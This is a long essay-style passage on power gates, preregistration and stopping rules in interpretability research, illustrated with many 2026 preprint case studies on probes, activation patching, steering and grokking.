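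They tried their checks on 11,716 comparisons of blood pressure drugs in which the drugs should not have differed. Only 13.9% passed every limit, and in that group the average systematic error fell from 0.38 to zero on a logarithmic scale. This is good evidence that the checks as a whole catch biased studies, but it shows little about the power limit, because the other four limits test for confounding, unrepresentative patients and similar problems.

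A drug-safety study, *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data*, applied such limits when testing whether the anti-inflammatory drug Remicade raises the risk of an eye disease. Three quarters of its analyses failed, and the researchers did not review those estimates. They note that they could repeat the study as more data accumulate.

An interpretability team could have a script compute the estimate and its standard error, encrypt both without displaying them, and send the key to someone outside the team. The key holder would release it once enough other teams had contributed to a shared pool. This commits the team to one analysis and preserves the estimate even if the activations are later lost. But it only works if other teams contribute and someone is willing to keep the key for years. Otherwise, it is easier to publish the data without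 computing the effect.

### Does exploration need rules fixed in advance?

Physiologists argued about this in 2026. *Role of prespecified analysis plans in physiological research*, an editorial, had recommended fixed analysis plans for human, animal and laboratory studies. In *Prespecified analysis plans are not suitable for exploratory experimental physiology research*, Richter, Kiens and Mackey (2026) replied that such plans would put an end to exploratory work. They argue that the outcome of a basic experiment should be unpredictable, and that the purpose of measuring thousands of molecules at once is to choose outcomes and form hypotheses after seeing the results. They also point out that many clinical trials are unreliable despite compulsory registration. Instead of requiring analysis plans, they would ask researchers to reproduce a new finding in a second group of subjects.

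*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) raises the same worry about natural language processing, in a dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of preregistration. The opponent describes a study of multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages. The study found that the model could transfer what it learned in one language to another, even across scripts, and that this worked best between languages with similar structures. He asks how the researchers could have foreseen which properties of the languages would matter. The supporter answers that they could have defined the range of their search beforehand, or left the work unregistered as exploratory.

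Rasmussen, Bailey and Stewart (2026), in *Transparency as the foundation of discovery*, give an answer similar to Richter and colleagues'. They say exploratory researchers may analyse their data however they like if they don't describe the result as a formal test. But they acknowledge that editors and reviewers often push exploratory researchers to name a main finding and state it in confirmatory terms. This pressure makes it hard to keep a result honestly labelled through publication.

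This argument is mostly about hypotheses and expected outcomes, and a power gate requires neither. Richter and colleagues recommend a second group of subjects, but replication can protect exploratory research only if that group also has adequate power. If the true difference is 0.3, one set of 12 false claims has a 17% chance of showing it, and two independent sets have only a 3% chance of both showing it.

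A more philosophical objection comes from Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*. Supporters of preregistration say it helps readers judge whether a hypothesis passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Rubin replies that this is the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severity, in which it matters how the researcher arrived at the test. Karl Popper's measure depends only on the evidence e, the hypothesis h and background knowledge b:

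$$\text{Severity} = \frac{p(e \mid h, b)}{p(e \mid b)}$$

A researcher's unreported analyses and private motives do not enter this ratio, so Rubin concludes that a registered plan can't help anyone evaluate it.

Power does affect the ratio, however. Suppose e is a significant difference in the predicted direction, h is a true difference of 0.3, and background knowledge implies no difference, so e has a 2.5% chance of appearing anyway. With 17% power the ratio is about 7, and with 80% power it is 32. This gives a follower of Popper a reason to care whether a study had enough data, but not when its authors did the calculation.

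Rubin also disputes the usual account of multiple testing. He argues that if a researcher makes a claim about only one hypothesis, testing others doesn't raise that claim's error rate. But searching many layers can still mislead an exploratory team. If it tests 32 unrelated layers at the 5% level and none of them separates the groups, it has an 81% chance of finding at least one significant layer. The team will probably follow up on noise in its next experiment, however philosophers define the error rate of the resulting claim.

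His other argument supports strict gates. He says that when a registered plan lets researchers change the analysis in response to the sample, nobody knows the false-positive rate of the whole procedure. The same problem arises if researchers may waive a gate after an encouraging early look at the data.

### Finding an effect much larger than the threshold

Some major discoveries need very few cases. In the comments on Gelman's post, a reader gives the example of Barry Marshall, who infected himself with the bacterium now known to cause stomach ulcers, fell ill, and later shared a Nobel prize for the discovery. An experiment with one subject would have failed any power calculation that assumed a modest effect.

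The transcript team's gate would make this kind of mistake, which a simple gate has no good way to avoid. It stops the study because the data can't reliably detect an AUROC of 0.70, but the same data would detect 0.80 about 98% of the time. A team that cares about 0.70 presumably cares about 0.95 even more. If the true AUROC were 0.95, stopping would make the team miss an effect that the data would almost certainly detect.

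A second, higher threshold solves most of the problem. Before the analysis, the team could write a script that computes the AUROC but reports only whether it is above 0.85. If nothing separates the groups, the computed AUROC would exceed 0.85 by chance fewer than three times in 100,000 at one layer, and in fewer than one in a thousand searches over 32 layers. At one layer, it would exceed 0.85 about once in a thousand times if the true AUROC were 0.58, more than four times in five if it were 0.90, and almost always if it were 0.95.

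If the alarm does not go off, the team has still computed something about the effect. It should report that result as evidence against a very large separation at the layers it tested. If the alarm goes off, the team should first check for confounding by transcript length or formatting.

Stopping before the effect is computed also leaves the team free to use the 12 transcripts in other ways. *The power and pitfalls of underpowered studies* (2024) suggests that a small study can still be valuable when the hypothesis test is only a small part of it and the data are rich. Reading the 12 false claims closely might show when the model makes them, without comparing activations.

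### When another analysis costs almost nothing

Stopping a probe early saves only a few seconds of computing on activations that already exist, while stopping a clinical trial early spares patients and money. In her paper on experiments with AI agents, Vaccaro quotes a similar objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubted the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

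She replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but each attempt is expensive. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but fixed test sets and standard scores limit the choices. Experiments with AI agents are both cheap and flexible, so researchers can try variations until one works, and readers never see the others. She compares them to reviews of published studies, where researchers can also reanalyse the data many times with little effort, and many of these reviews are now registered in advance. The same argument applies to probing stored activations.

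Søgaard and colleagues start from much the same facts but argue that language research needs preregistration less than medicine does, because its experiments are fast, others can repeat them, and most mistakes harm nobody. They would require preregistration only for confirmatory research in high-risk applications, such as medical or legal systems, because extra checks reduce true findings as well as false ones.

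Their point about lost discoveries applies to power gates. If the true AUROC is 0.70, the transcript team's cancelled analysis had about a 70% chance of detecting it. The usual 80% requirement is a convention, and a team that can easily check a false lead might reasonably accept less. At 60% power, the smallest detectable AUROC falls to 0.69 and the gate passes. The team has to choose the required power, like the threshold, before it calculates the gate.

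Vaccaro is right about the danger of unlimited searching, but her remedy, registering and reporting choices, would still allow an underpowered analysis. Although the probe itself takes little work, the best reason to stop is that a promising separation leads to patching and steering experiments, and later to other people building on the result. This follow-up work can take weeks, and at low power a large share of the promising separations are false.

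If computing is cheap, the team may also be able to collect more data instead. The archive has one false claim for roughly every 18 transcripts. If that is the model's natural rate, the team would need about 106 more transcripts to get the six extra false claims required to pass the original gate. Generating and labelling those may well be cheaper than following up one false lead. Neither this nor fast replication by other researchers is possible if the archive comes from a model that no longer runs or from a rare incident.

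### Four policies compared

The right policy depends mainly on what will happen to the result and whether new data are available:

| Policy | What the team gains | Main danger | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and compute nothing | Nobody can misread or build on a noisy estimate | The team misses a large effect | People would treat any result as a verdict, or follow-up is expensive |
| Compute and report only an interval | A rough estimate that others can use | Readers look only at whether the interval excludes zero, or the team publishes selectively | The team has fixed one analysis and will publish it whatever the result |
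| Compute but seal the result for later pooling | An estimate that nobody selected for its size | The seal breaks, or nobody ever pools the results | Several teams follow one protocol and an outsider holds the key |
| Compute freely and label it exploratory | The best chance of an unexpected pattern | The label disappears as others cite the result | Fresh data are cheap and the team will test each lead on them before relying on it |

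An interval is also the better choice when a decision can't wait. If a company must decide this week whether to deploy a monitor, a rough estimate is more useful than none, as long as the decision-maker considers the whole interval.

In exploratory work on models that anyone can run, computing the effect without a gate and then testing it on fresh transcripts will often be better than using a gate. Researchers must set aside enough new cases for an adequately powered test, so the power calculation moves to the second stage. The case for stopping is strongest when the team has a small, fixed archive of rare behaviour, no second dataset and an audience eager for an answer. Even then, the team should add an alarm for very large effects and publish the data if it can.

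## What have interpretability studies done with such gates?

Interpretability researchers have cancelled or withheld analyses for several reasons, including low power. The known cases come from 2026 preprints, most by single authors who set their own gates and judged whether their studies passed. The cases differ in what the gate measured, what the researcher had already seen, what they stopped, and what they concluded.

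### Too little power to confirm a small effect

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for traces of the option a language model doesn't choose. The model reads a description of a small graph and picks one of two branches, A or B, to reach a reward. Sion tested whether a probe could predict, from the activations just before the answer, where the rejected branch would have led. In the final version, the graphs come in pairs. The rejected branch has two possible continuations, one of which is a dead end, and the two swap roles between the graphs in a pair, so a probe without information about the swap is right half the time.

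The probe was right 52.1% of the time on 141 families of related graphs (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%, p = 0.18). Sion estimated that a fresh test set of about 600 families would have about 35% power to detect a true advantage of 2 percentage points over guessing. Sion therefore didn't build it, citing the worry that readers would mistake a weak preregistered test for a general refutation. Sion closed the study as exploratory and reported the rejected path as "not detected".

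Low power did stop this test, but the power calculation used the effect size Sion had just observed. That result was compatible with anything from a 2-point disadvantage to an advantage of almost 6 points. Power of 35% to detect a 2-point advantage implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the same 600 families could have detected a 3.6-point advantage with 80% power. Whether that is good enough depends on the smallest advantage that would matter, which the observed advantage doesn't determine. Alternatively, about 1,900 families would have given 80% power to detect a 2-point advantage. They would probably have cost a few dollars, since the whole project had spent only $4.24 on rented computing.

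A study from outside interpretability also stopped after a first look at the effect, though with a threshold fixed in advance. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proposes a way to bound the error in a model's stated probabilities without labelled answers. The researchers set their thresholds using a simulated power study, and a pilot gave early estimates of the effect. In one case, the estimate was 0.0128, just below the threshold of 0.013. They cancelled the main data collection for that case and kept to the decision despite the narrow miss.

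### A saturated measurement in Llama

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, studied what makes a model refuse a harmful request. Using pairs of requests that differ in their harmful content, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from the model's run on one request into its run on the other and measured the change in two internal readouts, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. Copying only a few chosen directions showed what fraction of the full effect those directions account for. For example, if copying the full activations changes the refusal readout by 0.08 and copying only the chosen directions changes it by 0.02, the fraction is 0.25.

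In OLMo-3-7B, the full patch moved the refusal readout by −0.083. In Llama-3.1-8B, the changes varied in sign from pair to pair, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same patch moved Llama's moral judgement consistently, so the method was not broken. Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests before any patching, so its refusal readout was saturated near its maximum and could not respond to the patch.

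Saturation makes the fraction unstable because its denominator, the full effect, is then close to zero. If the restricted effect is 0.02, a full effect of 0.01 gives a fraction of 2, and a full effect of −0.01 gives −2. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to compare the fractions for refusal and judgement. Each should lie between 0 and 1, but the confidence interval for the comparison ran from −2.3 to 4.9.

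Before repeating the experiment with more pairs, Reblitz-Richardson calculated the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for different sample sizes from the variation in the first run's saved arrays. No feasible number of pairs would have resolved the comparison, so Reblitz-Richardson dropped the repeat run and declared the affected Llama fractions void. The preprint's general rule is that if no feasible sample is large enough, the problem lies in the instrument. A later comparison at an earlier layer, before Llama's response was fixed, produced usable fractions.

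This was a sensible use of a power calculation, and it took only an afternoon. But Reblitz-Richardson had already seen the erratic refusal results, and the saved arrays contained the effect, so the gate stopped a second attempt to measure a known effect.

The same project also went ahead with a comparison that had low power. According to a preregistered power table, 42 pairs would be too few to resolve the difference between the two fractions in a replication in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson computed the difference anyway as a secondary result and reported it as unresolved, at 0.21 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Because the power table came first, readers had no reason to take the wide interval as evidence of no difference.

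### Comparing two effects by their MDEs

The first OLMo analysis had only 11 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal depends on features outside the moral directions because one patch had an effect larger than its minimum detectable effect (MDE) and another did not. A rerun with 23 pairs and a direct comparison of fractions led to the weaker conclusion that the moral directions carry part of the refusal effect (−0.028 of the full −0.083).

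Reblitz-Richardson warns against the reasoning behind the first verdict, because whether an effect clears its MDE depends on the sample as well as the model. The MDE for refusal was 0.024 with 23 pairs. With 11 pairs and equally variable data, it would have been about 0.034. An effect of 0.028 would then count as undetected with 11 pairs and detected with 23, even though the model was the same.

The MDE also differs between outcomes. For moral judgement it was 0.0086, because that readout varied less. The moral directions changed judgement by 0.0237, nearly three times its MDE, but the same change in refusal would have been just below the refusal MDE.

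The transcript team could make this mistake if it studied two models. Suppose one gives an AUROC of 0.76 and the other 0.72, each with an MDE of 0.74. The team can't conclude that only the first model represents false claims differently, because the two estimates differ by less than half a standard error of either one. It should estimate the difference between the models, with an interval. Reblitz-Richardson did this when comparing the moral directions with random ones, and the interval for the difference, 0.020 to 0.043, excluded zero.

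The second verdict also changed, this time because of a better experiment rather than a larger sample. When Reblitz-Richardson increased the number of moral directions from 1 to 16, the directions' share of the judgement effect rose from 5% to 66%, while their share of the refusal effect levelled off near 30% at three directions. Reblitz-Richardson now concludes that refusal uses only a harm-related part of what the model represents about morality.

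### Power checks that came too late

*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) concerns grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalise. The registered plan required a power calculation before the analysis, but nobody ran it until the results were in. It showed that the registered statistic had a power of 0.00 at every simulated effect size, including zero. A working test would have given some false positives even with no effect, so this one could hardly ever give a positive result. Running the calculation on schedule would have exposed the problem before anybody relied on the test.

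The late power calculation was still useful for another statistic, a ratio of two standard deviations. The study had about 76% power to detect a 1.5-fold ratio, and the observed ratio was 5.56. The study did have a gate, which required 12 of 16 items to be complete, but according to the preprint this measured checkpoint availability, not statistical power.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* also discovered only after a null result that it had too little power. Both preprints had planned the right check but left it out of the sequence of work.

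### An experiment that Pinto did not launch

The clearest case of stopping before computing an effect was unrelated to power. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in a tool-using agent. For each model, it varied the strength of the steering vector to find where the vector had half of its full effect. Llama-3.1-8B needed more strength as an agent than in chat (5.9 against 4.8), while Qwen2.5-7B needed less (20.6 against 33.0).

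Pinto wanted to know whether the agent's scaffold, the format instructions around its task, causes this shift. He preregistered an experiment that would edit the format and leave the task information unchanged, and estimated that it would cost about $205. Before it could run, it had to pass a gate that needed no generated text. The gate checked whether the task information was still recoverable after each edit and whether the readout could rank the edits. It included a placebo edit without content, which should have passed if the gate was well calibrated.

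Pinto applied the gate to six combinations of model family and readout horizon, the point at which the measurement is taken. The readout could not rank the edits in any of the six, so he had no valid readout and did not launch the experiment, though he had the money and statistical power for it. Two combinations came close but failed for opposite reasons, and he writes that "neither is a power problem".

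If he had used only the first readout horizon, the causal part of the experiment would have been possible in two model families, the required minimum, under every variation he tried. He refused because he would have been choosing the horizon after seeing which one passed, and the registration was meant to prevent that. He also scored four repairs to the gate's reference set, but adopted none of them. Under the conservative rule, each left only one family eligible.

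When Pinto applied the gate, he already knew about the shifts he wanted to explain and had seen results from a smaller format change, tested at three strengths on a different behaviour. But he had not seen the effect of the planned edits, because he had not yet done the runs that would show it. He therefore reports the difference between chat and agent without claiming that the scaffold causes it. He also limits his claim that the readout fails to the 2024-era models he tested, since the one newer model he tried behaved differently.

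His records describe the reason for the stop in two ways. The appendix attributes the stop to the readout, while his list of registered studies refers to an analysis showing that the planned verdict was "unreachable at the affordable design". He wrote that analysis after seeing all six gate results, so it helps explain the stop but was not the gate.

Pinto designed a second experiment to test whether steering works differently when an agent reuses stored computations from earlier turns instead of recalculating them. The gate required both conditions to cover exactly the same items, but one covered 199 and the other 200. Pinto therefore left the main comparison unscored, even though he had already generated 7,400 runs for each condition.

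### A population that changes as the model learns

In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir trained a small model that applies the same four layers repeatedly to answer questions by following chains of relations in an artificial world with 40 possible answers. At a given point in training, Lam-Muir took the questions the model could not yet answer and trained a probe to predict the right answers from the model's activations. On English-like questions, the probe was correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing and 4.8% for guessing based on how common each answer was. The signal was weak but statistically significant (p = 0.013).

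Lam-Muir then wanted to track this signal during training, to see whether it grew before the model learned to answer. But a question counted only while the model was still getting it wrong, so questions left the sample as the model learned them. A rising curve could mean that the activations contained more information, or merely that the mix of questions had changed.

The gate required a fixed panel of at least two questions for each of the 40 answers, with every question still unanswered throughout a window of consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different stages of training). Lam-Muir could check this from the record of right and wrong answers, without collecting any activations. None of the 136 two-checkpoint windows qualified. The largest panel in such a window had 84 questions, more than the minimum of 80, but they covered too few of the answers. None of the longer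 windows qualified either, and no question remained eligible through the whole stage.

Lam-Muir considered and rejected five ways to get a curve anyway: smoothing it, shortening the window, moving the probe, relaxing the requirement, and inventing a new statistic for when the signal begins. Lam-Muir never collected the activations for the curve and classed the question as "not cleanly evaluable" in the preprint. More statistical power would not have helped, because even a precise curve would have mixed the same two kinds of change.

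This differs from the project's other "not evaluable" result, where the planned statistic made sense and only the held-out data were unsuitable. A study with better data could still answer that question.

The project also had a stop that failed, when an earlier version of the probe experiment ran to completion despite a halt and produced a p-value and a full breakdown by answer. Lam-Muir traces this to a check that confused one process with another and could not have verified what it was meant to verify. Since the result had already been computed, the only remedy left was to limit its use. Lam-Muir permanently withdrew its status as a confirmatory finding, even though it looked attractive, and repeated the experiment on independent data. The repeat was positive, but Lam-Muir still doesn't count the first result as confirmation.

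### Checks on the model and the instrument

Several researchers first tested whether the model could do the task. Sion's first candidate, Qwen3-4B, chose the right branch in 9 of 16 easy graphs (56%), below the preregistered minimum of 70%, so Sion ran none of the planned probe experiments on it. Two larger models also failed a screening, and a third, Gemma-4-31B, passed. At this point Sion had seen only the models' answers. Sion concluded that the models that failed were unsuitable for the study, since a model can guess without representing where each path leads.

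For the main test on Gemma, Sion set a rule that the sample would count as insufficient if it had fewer than 180 usable pairs of graphs or fewer than 100 families. The test went ahead with 293 pairs from 200 families. The probe identified the target in both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, against 19.5% for a baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice. The rule resembles a power gate, but it sets a minimum number of examples without specifying what effect that many examples could detect.

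Sion later stopped a second confirmatory test for a different reason. The protocol was ready when exploratory results showed that the task could be solved by elimination. Only two states were possible at the relevant step, so a method that recognised the chosen state could name the other. This method scored 82%, against 69% for the probe. Sion suspended the test before generating any data for it and redesigned the graphs. As with Lam-Muir's training curve, a larger sample would have made the result more precise without correcting the flaw in what the test measured.

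Other gates test whether an instrument is accurate enough. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) describes an attempt to study a pair of features in Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations from such features. The researchers required a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.02 between the model's output probabilities with and without the reconstruction. The model answered 125 of 128 inputs correctly, but no reconstruction met this limit, so none of the 64 input pairs was eligible. The researchers did not run the causal comparison, and they conclude only that the reconstruction was inadequate, not that the features have no effect.

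*Look Before You Steer* (2026) takes a similar precaution in a study of which features are easy to steer with. A condition counts as "well-identified" only if at least half of its features reach the required effect within the tested range of steering strengths and the text stays coherent across most of that range. This check uses the features' responses to steering, so it leaves unexamined only the relationship under study, between a feature's geometry and how well it steers.

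An instrument check is much less useful if the main result is computed at the same time. In the first run of Sion's redesigned experiment, the probe had to pass a positive control by identifying a state on the chosen path at least 80% of the time, but it did so only 40% of the time. By then Sion had also computed the main result, 47.9% accuracy for the rejected path, which looked like a null. Sion classed the result as inconclusive, added more graphs, and chose a new layer using only the positive control. The probe then passed with 89%. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* similarly records one registered probe test as "unscorable" because its sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Later exploratory probes could read a copied digit, but only at the digit's own position in the text.

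### Gates that test the result itself

Some other preprints, like the capitulation study, use "gate" to mean a filter on results. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audits activation probes in 20 domains, including data protection law. Its preregistered gate required the probe to significantly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 domains, and the probe did so in 11. The preprint reports this as a limit on the detector, but three of the nine failures were in domains with 36 or fewer examples, where the test may have lacked power. A power gate would have separated those domains from the two that failed despite having 100 examples each and a baseline that left room for improvement.

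*Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (Chachamovits, 2026) used gates to decide whether a new set of activation features deserved further study. In the first test, the features had to raise the AUROC by at least 0.05 on sealed data. They raised it by 0.0009, with a 99% interval from −0.005 to 0.007. That interval lies far below 0.05, so the test was precise enough to rule out an improvement of the required size. A failed power gate cannot rule out an improvement, because it stops the study before the effect is computed.

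The second test compared 15 versions of the features on development data, and none passed, so Chachamovits did not use the two portions of the data reserved for selection and final evaluation. The signed plan had called for selection on one of those portions, but the gate used development results that Chachamovits already knew to be tiny. This is closer to futility stopping than to a power gate.

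### Which gates were strict?

The table sorts the failed and skipped gates by the three parts of a strict gate. It includes the numerical-precision gate that stopped one of Hu and colleagues' planned experiments.

| Case | What the gate tested | Fixed in advance? | Blind to the effect? | Effect left uncomputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto, scaffold edits | Whether a readout could rank the edits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
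| Pinto, stored computations | Whether both conditions covered the same items | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lam-Muir, training curve | Whether a fixed panel of questions existed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sion, Qwen3-4B | Whether the model could do the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues, planned edits | Numerical precision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* | Pilot estimate against a power-based threshold | Yes | No | Only the main collection |
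| Sion, new test set | Power | No | No | Only the new test |
| Reblitz-Richardson, Llama | Power | No | No | Only the repeat run |
| *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* | Power | Yes | No | No |
| *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* | Power | Planned but skipped | No | No |
| Sion, first positive control | Sensitivity of the probe | Yes | No | No |
| Chachamovits, second test | The effect itself | Not shown | No | Only the reserved data |

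The strict gates all tested something other than power. When power was the issue, the researchers had already seen at least a first estimate of the effect. The attempt to study features in Gemma-2-2B also counts as strict if its cap was set before the check.

Brief searches of recent preprints on probes, features and steering found no clear case of a power gate that failed before anyone had seen an effect. One may well exist in an appendix. A team that stops this early has little to publish, and once activations are on disk, computing the effect takes less work than computing the power.

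The closest case to a feasibility gate is a third analysis that Pinto registered but has not run. It would test whether geometric properties of the steering vectors predict the shift between chat and agent across four models. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so an exact two-sided permutation test can't produce a p-value below 2/24, or 0.083. The test therefore has no power at a 5% threshold, whatever the true effect. Pinto points out this limit but doesn't give it as the reason for not running the analysis, so the case doesn't count as a gate.

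### What case reports can and cannot show

These cases show that some researchers will keep to a gate even when it works against them. Pinto gave up a main experiment that a slightly different rule would have allowed, and the calibration study counted a miss of 0.0002 as a failure. The checks can also require few resources, since Pinto's needed no generated text and Lam-Muir's needed only a record of right and wrong answers.

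These examples can't show how often gates work. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the preprint describes only the measurement failures the project caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many were missed. The whole collection of examples has the same bias, because researchers who quietly loosened a threshold are unlikely to write about it, and those who publish a detailed account of a stopped experiment probably care about such rules more than most.

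A stopped analysis also cannot show that stopping was the right decision. Nobody knows whether Pinto's edits would have shifted the response, or whether the estimate would have misled anyone. The two studies that checked power late give more direct evidence on this point, because readers can compare the result with the power. In the grokking study, the registered statistic could not have detected the effects it was meant to find. Both studies support calculating power early, but neither shows what a team does when it calculates power first and finds that it is too low.

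## How can the gate itself be wrong?

A gate can stop a study that could have answered its question, or let through one that couldn't. Preregistration doesn't prevent either mistake, because a bad rule can be preregistered too. The cases below are all 2026 preprints. Three, on grokking, model merging and network representations, examine models' internals. The others study models' outputs, human brain recordings or ordinary software, but a gate for a probe can have the same faults.

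### Thresholds that nobody had piloted

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to know whether a language model can predict from part of a worked arithmetic solution whether the final answer will be right. They used commercial interfaces, without access to the model's internals. Before testing the idea, they set a gate in each of two campaigns that required the model's judgements to be repeatable. Both gates failed, after a total of 52,988 requests, including failed connections and abandoned runs. The two verdicts are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

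In one campaign, the model judged four solutions to each problem twice. The gate required a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings, but it was only 0.40. The model's probabilities had hardly changed, with a median shift of 0.007. However, in about 84% of problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so their probabilities were nearly identical. The closest two typically differed by less than a billionth, so a tiny shift was enough to swap them. More sampling wouldn't have helped much. In a simulation with 748,000 requests, the gate failed in all 500 runs.

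In the other campaign, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 identical requests after at least a day. Each asked for a ranking of ten solutions. The gate required 99 of the 100 rankings to match exactly, but only 78 did. They first blamed overnight changes, but later found about 80% agreement between requests sent on the same day. Across four providers, typical agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

The gates failed correctly, since the model couldn't produce a repeatable ranking. The mistake was to choose thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99 without first measuring how consistently the model could rank. A pilot of about a thousand requests would have exposed the problem. It might also have led to a better design, such as combining nine rankings into one, which raised exact agreement to 99.9% in a simulation.

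Asjad (2026) made a similar mistake with a software tool in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, which tested how well language models improve decompiled code (source code reconstructed from a finished program). Asjad registered a tool for checking whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and required at least 20% of the comparisons to be informative. Only 9.2% were, partly because the tool didn't support a type of jump instruction that the decompiler often produces. Three of the six hypotheses became untestable. Asjad notes that trying one example beforehand would have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

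*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* set a threshold that its calculations could not realistically meet. It compared the weights of separately trained networks and required the results from 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic to agree to within one part in a million. Each result was a sum over 227,313 weights, and rounding error in such a sum can be roughly 57 times the permitted difference. All 240 comparisons failed, even though the networks' units were matched up the same way at both precisions. The researchers kept the registered verdict of "undetermined" and reported a more suitable criterion as exploratory.

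### A test that cannot reach significance

Asjad also registered a test that could not succeed. The study compared code quality for five pairs of inputs with a signed-rank test and required p < 0.05. This test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If there is no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The most extreme result is five differences in the same direction. This happens in two of the 32 patterns, all positive or all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

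$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^5} = 0.0625$$

The smallest two-sided p-value an exact sign test can give with n pairs is 2^(1−n), so reaching p < 0.05 requires at least six pairs. A team that tests 32 layers with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 11.

For the same five pairs, the usual power formula gives a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 0.101 at 80% power, even though the registered test has no power. A power gate that relied on the formula could therefore have passed.

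To fix the problem, Asjad added more code samples under rules registered before each extension. With 12 pairs, one comparison was significant (p = 0.021). With all 25, the effect was close to zero and had changed sign (p = 0.65). Asjad reported both results and left the original hypothesis undecided.

Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, found a similar fault in their study of sound and emotion. They edited 80 recordings at four strengths, averaged the model's predictions at each strength, and correlated the four averages with strength. One correlation was 1.0, but the smallest possible p-value with four points is 0.083, as in Pinto's planned test on four models. They replaced this test by calculating a trend for each recording and testing all 80 trends against zero.

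### Completed checkpoints are not power

The grokking study's gate measured the wrong thing, because it counted networks with saved checkpoints from before and after they learned to generalise. The gate required at least 12 such networks, and three configurations had 0, 11 and 16, so only one passed.

The registered test was for a change in the number of peaks in the distribution of overlaps between networks. The late power calculation put its power at 0.00. The measured change was 0.012, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.034, so it is weak evidence on whether the distribution changed. The power figure is provisional because the simulations only covered changes up to 0.02 and used values affected by an error in the study's code.

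The minimum of 12 networks was not based on the size of effect that 12 networks could detect. The study also compared networks in pairs, and 16 networks make 120 pairs but provide only 16 independent observations. The configuration with 11 networks may have been nearly as informative as the one that passed, or both may have been inadequate.

Checking for missing data is useful but not enough, because a complete dataset can still be too small. The simplest fix is to base the gate on the minimum detectable effect (MDE), so that no study can pass without a power calculation.

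### Why small pilots understate the noise

Many gates need a standard deviation, which teams often estimate from a small pilot. The estimated variance is correct on average, but underestimates are more common than overestimates, which tend to be larger. If the data are normally distributed, a pilot of five pairs underestimates the variance 59% of the time. In 26% of such pilots, the estimate is less than half the true variance, so the team would plan less than half the sample it needs. With 20 pairs, this happens about 4% of the time.

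A gate makes the problem worse by selecting low estimates of the noise. A team whose pilot understates the noise is more likely to pass, so underestimates are more common among studies that pass than among all the pilots.

In Asjad's study, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for 12 textbook functions was projected from the first five to be 0.065, but it was actually 0.133, about twice as large, because the added functions varied more than the first five. For newly written functions, the projected MDE was 0.030 and the actual MDE was 0.039. When Asjad repeated that part of the study with identical inputs, the MDE rose to 0.056 because a language model doesn't give the same answers every time.

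A cautious team can use an upper limit for the standard deviation instead of the estimate. Multiplying the estimate by 1.56 after a pilot of five pairs, or by 1.18 after 20, gives a limit that the team can be 80% sure isn't too low. For Asjad's textbook functions, the correction would have raised the projected MDE from 0.065 to 0.10, which is still too low. The correction allows for chance, but it can't compensate for a pilot whose examples are more alike than those in the main study.

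Treating related examples as independent also underestimates the noise. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a study of model behaviour, acknowledged in its plan that its intervals would be too narrow because its 60 games per condition included repeated plays of the same game instances.

### When the control passes and the null is still uninformative

An instrument can pass its positive control and still miss a smaller effect. Zhang and Yao had this problem when they asked whether a person's brain activity tracks that person's own ratings of music, using scalp recordings from 31 listeners with about 30 rated excerpts each.

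As a control, they predicted from the recordings how far into the session each excerpt had been played. This should be possible because alertness and electrode contact drift over time, and it worked for 29 of the 31 listeners. They then ran 248 tests for links between brain activity and ratings. Only nine had p < 0.05, fewer than the 12 expected by chance, and none survived correction for multiple tests.

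A simulation showed that this isn't good evidence of no link. With about 30 excerpts per person, the analysis would detect a correlation of 0.40 only 13% of the time (10% elsewhere in the paper). Detecting it with 80% power would have required 314 excerpts per person. Zhang and Yao therefore don't treat the result as evidence against individual correlations below about 0.5.

They also measured the problem directly in another dataset, using the brain's response to a tone. The response was clear in the group average. With 240 tones per person, they could detect it in 96% of the 75 listeners, but with 30 tones in only 53%.

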